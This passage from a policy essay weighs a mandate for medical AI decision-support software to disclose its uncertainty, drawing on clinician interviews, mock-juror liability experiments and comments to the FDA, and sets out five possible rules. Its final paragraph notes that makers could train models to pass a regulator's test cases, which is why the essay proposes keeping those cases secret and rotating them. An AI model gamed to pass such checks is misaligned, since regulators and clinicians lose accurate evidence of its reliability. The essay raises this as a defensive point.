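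A confidence display would have few chances to change decisions made this way. It might matter when the clinician was still unsure, which is when some said they turned to the AI for a second opinion. But one dermatologist would remove a doubtful mole even if the AI called it benign, so a figure of "95% benign" might make no difference. The display could affect newcomers more, and they are also the least able to tell when a confident answer is wrong. Experienced melanographers had noticed new colleagues using the software as a guide, and one recalled relying on it most when she started.

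Neither study can show how common these views are. Partridge and colleagues recruited mainly through their own professional networks, and all the Singapore doctors worked at one clinic, alongside some of the researchers. Surveys could reach more people, but their questions are often too broad to help. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a survey in which 73.1% of clinicians regarded "lack of trust, transparency, or biases" as critical barriers to AI. A clinician who worried only about bias would count towards that total, so the figure does not measure how many want software to show its uncertainty.

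### Whether clinicians use what they ask for

Requests for information are weak evidence that people will use it. The interviews recorded what clinicians remembered and wanted, not what they opened or read. No one appears to have published a count of how often clinicians consult the source attributes in an American record system or the performance figures in a manual. Record software could easily log this, and the counts would be directly relevant to the proposal to abolish the source attributes as a needless burden.

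The closest behavioural evidence comes from experiments and fits the melanoma interviews fairly well. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study moved their ratings only about a tenth of the way towards the software's, as one might expect if they mainly wanted to confirm their own view. The experiment did not give them the training data or validation results that clinicians ask for, so it does not show whether those would have changed how much they relied on the software.

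No country appears to have required CDS to show case-level uncertainty on screen and then compared how much clinicians relied on the software before and after. The American source attributes describe products rather than individual cases, and the European oversight duty does not yet apply to devices.

Comparing products that already show uncertainty with products that do not would be a poor way to judge whether showing it helps. A maker who adds a range may also have built a better model, and hospitals that choose such products may train their staff more carefully. Outcome data are also scarce. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials for only 34 of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices, and only three of those trials mainly measured an outcome such as death or serious illness. They found trials through links on the FDA's pages, so they could have missed some that started after authorisation,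 but a fuller count would have to be many times larger to allow a fair comparison between displays.

Hospitals could produce better evidence by switching on the same display at different times. For a sepsis alarm, they would record each score, the staff's response and whether the patient had sepsis, for several months before and after the change. Hospitals still waiting for the display would show whether practice was changing without it.

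## Arguments for and against a mandate, and the forms it could take

Neither side can study an existing mandate to disclose uncertainty in individual cases, so both have to predict how software makers, hospitals and clinicians would respond to one. Some of these predictions can draw on evidence, including experiments on whom jurors blame when a doctor and an AI disagree. Much also depends on what the rule requires. Filing an estimate with a regulator and showing a range beside every score would impose different burdens and could be evaded in different ways.

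### What supporters expect a mandate to fix

A hospital choosing between two sepsis scores often cannot tell which is better. The audits of FDA summaries found a public sensitivity figure for at most a third of AI devices. If buyers cannot tell which products are reliable, they have little reason to pay more for reliable ones, and makers have little reason to build them.

Large hospitals can demand figures in their contracts or test the software themselves, but small ones mostly cannot. A more serious problem is that published figures may not be comparable. One maker may report a sensitivity of 85% and another 80%, but the second product could be better if the first maker counted alerts that came after a doctor had already ordered antibiotics. Disclosure would help buyers compare products only if the regulator also specified the test. Helping buyers compare products is a reason to require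 performance statements, but it does little to justify requiring a range on the screen.

Supporters also argue that a mandate would remove the advantage makers gain from sounding certain. If one product shows "30% (18% to 45%)" and a rival product shows only "30%", a buyer may think the rival product is more precise, even if its unreported range is wider.

Economic theory gives a reason to doubt that a mandate is necessary. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that if disclosure is inexpensive and truthful, sellers with good news will reveal it and buyers will assume the worst about the rest, so nearly everyone ends up disclosing. But this works only if buyers notice when a seller discloses nothing, and CDS buyers do not appear to. Only six of the 130 deployed tools in the scoping review put an interval around a probability or score. But there is little evidence that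 disclosing uncertainty reduces sales, and the physicians who reviewed spinal scans trusted the software more when it showed its uncertainty.

The third argument is that if physicians have to answer for the result, it seems fair to tell them what the maker knows about the software's weaknesses. Physicians interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* accepted that they remain responsible for decisions, but pointed out that they do not control how AI tools are designed or work. One would have liked developers to share the responsibility but thought it unlikely. Patients in the study insisted that a physician be responsible. The American Medical Association adopted a policy in June 2026 that CDS should give physicians information they can "understand, evaluate, and trust". However, a physician who has seen a warning may also be easier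 to blame.

### What opponents expect to go wrong

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two American law professors, made the general case against disclosure duties in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argued that lawmakers like these duties because they seem cheap and provoke little opposition, but that readers seldom read the information, often misunderstand it and rarely decide better because of it. A single disclosure can be too long to absorb, and even short ones compete for attention when there are many. For *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to online software shops and found that only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement.

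Clinicians are better placed than those shoppers to use disclosures. Someone may take out a mortgage only twice in a lifetime, but a nurse sees the sepsis score every shift and can learn what a range means. Hospitals also employ people to read technical documents. Disclosure can work even when few people read it. After the United States required food labels to state trans fat content from 2006, many manufacturers changed their recipes. A software maker that had to publish a poor sensitivity figure might likewise improve the model first. But this argument applies only to figures about the product, since a range beside a patient's score has no effect unless someone at the bedside reads it.

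The worry about crowded screens is therefore strongest for case-level displays. Suppose a nurse reviews 40 scores in a shift and four are unreliable. If every score has a range, the nurse has to interpret 40 ranges to find the four. A flag that appears only on those four would take much less attention, although it might make the nurse less careful with the other 36.

A mandate would also force makers with poorly calibrated models to display an uncertainty estimate. If only 15 of 100 patients given a 30% risk develop sepsis, "30% (25% to 35%)" is worse than a bare "30%", because the range makes the estimate seem more reliable but excludes the actual rate of 15%. Supporters can answer that many products already show a percentage, so clinicians already see inaccurate ones. That is a good argument for requiring makers to check calibration, but it does not justify adding a range before they have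 done so.

Makers might also redesign products to escape the rule. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) warned the FDA that under a framework with sharp category lines, "manufacturers may design around category boundaries rather than around actual risk". The American exemption already creates such a boundary, and the American Hospital Association (AHA) wants to widen the exemption by having the FDA make permanent its leniency towards software that gives only one recommendation. Lawmakers could reduce avoidance by attaching the duty to what the software does, whatever its status in device law. The certification rule for health records works this way, though the government has proposed to repeal that part of it.

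Finally, any new duty would add to a long list of requirements. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* reports that Britain's National Health Service has identified at least 29 compliance steps for deploying AI, 20 of which it considers legally necessary. A rule that made software slightly safer but led hospitals not to buy it could leave patients worse off, if the software would have helped them.

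### Whom jurors blame

An AI that correctly finds an abnormality can increase the legal risk for a radiologist who misses it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. Each read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer, and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

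The researchers randomly assigned jurors to one of five versions of the case. Some jurors learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of its "clear" results that are wrong, which was 1%. Others learned its false discovery rate, the share of its positive results that are wrong, which was 50%. The table shows how many sided with the patient, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

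| What jurors read | Brain bleed (652 jurors) | Cancer (682 jurors) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The error rates helped the radiologist considerably in the brain bleed case, but in the cancer case the drops were only six and seven percentage points. If the five groups were of equal size, each had about 136 jurors, so differences that small could easily be due to chance.

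Both error rates also favoured the defence. A radiologist has good reason to overrule an alert if half of the AI's alerts are false, and to accept a "clear" result if 99% of those results are right. The experiment did not test an AI whose alerts are right 95% of the time, so we don't know whether disclosing that figure would help or hurt the radiologist. The patient's lawyer could use it to argue that ignoring the alert was reckless. But the researchers suggest that the figures worked by reminding jurors that AI is imperfect. If so, even a low false discovery rate might help the radiologist.

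Those error rates are performance statements, so the result does not show what effect a warning about one patient would have, and no published experiment appears to have tested that. The effect probably depends on what the radiologist did with the advice. If the software reports "bleed, low confidence" and the radiologist wrongly overrules it, the radiologist can cite the low confidence as an excuse. If it reports "no bleed, low confidence" and the radiologist wrongly agrees, the patient's lawyer can say that the radiologist was warned.

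Legal pressure currently seems to favour following the software's advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) described a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a chemotherapy dose. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how reasonable the doctor's decision was. The table gives the average ratings from 1,202 American adults.

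| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | Doctor overruled the AI to give it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Following the AI raised a doctor's rating by about 0.4 points for either dose, slightly more than the 0.3 points for giving standard care. The 248 German physicians in the study, who resemble the experts that German courts appoint, also rated doctors higher for accepting standard advice than for rejecting it (6.03 against 5.31). A doctor who suspects that the software is wrong may therefore feel safer following it. If the software showed that its confidence was low, that doctor would have a documented reason to disagree, a benefit that accuracy experiments do not measure.

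Changing how radiologists work may protect them from liability as much as a disclosed number does. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up study with 282 participants, mock jurors again considered a missed brain bleed. About 75% found the radiologist at fault for reading the scan once, with the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing that result, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*.

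These experiments used short written cases, whereas real jurors hear experts and deliberate together. Many claims also settle before trial. Still, perceived liability can change behaviour even if no case reaches court. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) notes that perceived liability is likely to influence physicians who use AI, hospitals that adopt it and developers who create it.

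Makers could use warnings to shift blame to doctors. Under a doctrine that most American states accept, the maker of a drug or device can meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their doctor. Courts have not settled how this would apply to an on-screen confidence rating, but the doctrine gives makers a reason to warn too often. Suppose two products each make 100 errors in 1,000 cases. A careful maker flags 200 cases, which contain 60 of the errors, so 30% of the flagged results are wrong. A defensive maker flags 600 cases, which contain 80 errors, so only 13% are wrong. The error rate among unflagged cases is 5% for both products. The defensive maker can say that it warned the doctor about 80 errors instead of 60, even though its flags are a much weaker sign that a result is wrong.

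### What commenters told the FDA

In its 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA asked about accountability, including the duties of health systems after deployment and of vendors whose tools run on another company's model, according to Digital Health Insights. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice.

Provider groups want the makers of generative AI medical devices to be responsible for safety and performance, and argue that makers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026). In 2025, the AMA argued that the law should limit physicians' liability for AI errors. Hospitals and medical groups also said in an earlier consultation that monitoring AI devices was the manufacturers' responsibility, MedTech Dive reported.

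The providers' argument is convincing for facts that only the maker knows, such as what the training data contained. It is weaker for calibration at a particular hospital, because the hospital has the patient outcomes needed to check it, as the Michigan test of Epic's first sepsis model showed. If the law made only the maker responsible, hospitals might run fewer such tests.

The Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers, AI developers and health systems, wants evaluation to focus on specific clinical tasks and identify where a system performs reliably, where it does not and "what uncertainties remain". That would support a duty to produce evidence about uncertainty, though in this passage the Chamber does not call for showing it to clinicians. The Chamber also wants the FDA to count the harm from sending patients for unnecessary care as well as from failing to send them for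 care they need. Counting both would discourage software that escalates every doubtful case.

Some trade groups had resisted new duties before the paper appeared. In January 2025 comments quoted by RAPS, the device makers' association AdvaMed opposed new powers over generative AI until existing rules had been checked for gaps. CTA, which represents technology companies, asked the FDA to avoid "burdensome regulatory mandates". In the monitoring consultation, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association said "locked" models, which do not change by themselves, may not need monitoring after sale. But a locked model can still lose its calibration when patients or treatments change.

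### Five rules a legislator could write

A filing rule would make something like Health Canada's 2023 proposal compulsory:

> The maker shall give the regulator an estimate of how uncertain the software's outputs are for individual patients. It shall describe the method, list the sources of error that the estimate leaves out, and justify each omission.

Refitting a simple sepsis score 1,000 times would take little more than computer time. Doing the same for a large image model could be very expensive, and a company that builds on someone else's language model usually cannot retrain it. Makers would be tempted to choose the method that gives the narrowest range, but a competent reviewer could detect that choice from the list of omissions, and could also ask for the data and rerun the analysis. Hospitals and clinicians would learn nothing from the file unless the regulator published it.

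A labelling rule would put more useful group-level figures in the manual:

> For each test site, and for each band of scores or type of result, the instructions shall state how many test patients received that score or result and how many of them had the condition, with a 95% confidence interval. They shall also state how many patients received no result.

Reporting the observed rate of a condition in each band of predicted risk would take makers little work, because they could count the cases in their validation data. But they could hide errors by merging bands. Suppose a tool predicts a sepsis risk of about 25% for one group of patients and about 35% for another group of the same size, but the actual rates are 15% and 45%. If the maker puts both groups in a single band, the observed rate is 30%, which matches the average prediction. The regulator would therefore need to set the bands.

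Hospitals could check the label against their own outcomes. If the label gives a sepsis rate of 30% for a band of scores, and 40 of a hospital's first 100 patients in that band have sepsis, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in thirty. The maker may still have reported its test results honestly, since the hospital's patients could differ from those in the test. Either way, the hospital would know that it needed to recalibrate the score.

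A screen rule is what many people probably imagine when they hear "disclose uncertainty":

> Beside each patient's result, the software shall show how uncertain that result is, in the format and size that the regulator prescribes.

Clinicians would bear most of the burden of a mandate. If a hospital's staff look at 1,000 scores a day and each range takes two seconds to read, they will spend a combined 33 minutes a day reading ranges. A maker could comply by printing "moderate confidence" beside every result. An inspector could quickly confirm that the display exists, but would need outcomes for many patients to check whether low-confidence results are wrong more often. The regulator could require makers to publish the error rate at each confidence level, which would reveal if a product gives every result the same label.

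A warning rule would apply only to certain cases:

> The software shall show a warning when an important input is missing, out of date or outside the tested range. It shall withhold the result for patients in any group on which it has not been tested. The maker shall publish how often the software warns and withholds results, and the outcomes of the patients in those cases.

Makers could keep warnings rare by classifying few inputs as important, or warn constantly to protect themselves. They could also withhold results for hard cases to improve their reported accuracy, which is why the clause covers those patients' outcomes. A tester could easily check the warnings by deleting the lactate result from 50 stored records and seeing whether the software responds, without waiting to learn who had sepsis. It would be harder to agree on what counts as an untested group, and hospitals would have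 to pay for staff to assess the patients who get no score.

A proof rule would regulate the effect of the display and leave its design to the maker:

> If the software displays a probability or confidence rating, the maker shall show in a controlled study that the intended users decide correctly more often with that information than with the same advice alone. Rejecting correct advice shall count as an error.

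This would be the most expensive rule. A study large enough to detect an improvement of two percentage points could need about 15,000 readings, or 500 hours of clinicians' time at two minutes per reading. Small companies might not be able to afford it, and a new version of the software could require another study. Removing the display would be the cheapest way to avoid the study, so the rule could leave clinicians with less information. Makers could also choose cases that suit their display or compare it with a badly designed screen. A regulator could limit this by approving the protocol in advance and supplying test cases that the maker has not seen.

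The table shows what each clause would mean for the three products.

| Rule | Sepsis score | Mammogram reader | Language-model assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | Range from refitted models, with differences between hospitals listed if omitted | How much scores change with another scanner or a retrained model | How often the first diagnosis changes when the same question is repeated |
| Labelling | Sepsis rate in each score band at each test hospital | Cancer rate in each score band at each screening site | How often the right diagnosis came first, and how often it was absent |
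| Screen | "30% (18% to 45%)" | "Suspicious area, low confidence" | A probability beside each diagnosis |
| Warning | "No lactate result", or no score for an untested group such as pregnant women | No result for a blurred image, which goes to ordinary reading | A request for missing details, or no answer in an untested specialty |
| Proof | Nurses call a physician for the right patients more often | Radiologists make more correct recall decisions | Doctors reach the right diagnosis more often |

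The language-model assistant would be the hardest to check. In the United States it might also fall outside all five rules if they applied only to devices. The FDA acknowledges in its paper, as reported by RAPS, that the range of possible inputs and outputs for generative AI may be "too large for such testing to be practical". A tester can list the inputs to a sepsis score and delete them one at a time, but cannot list everything a doctor might leave out of a question. A regulator could instead test a sample of 200 realistic cases, remove one crucial fact from each, such as a pregnancy or a current drug, and count how often the assistant asks for it. The regulator would have to keep the cases secret and replace them regularly, because makers could otherwise train their models to pass.
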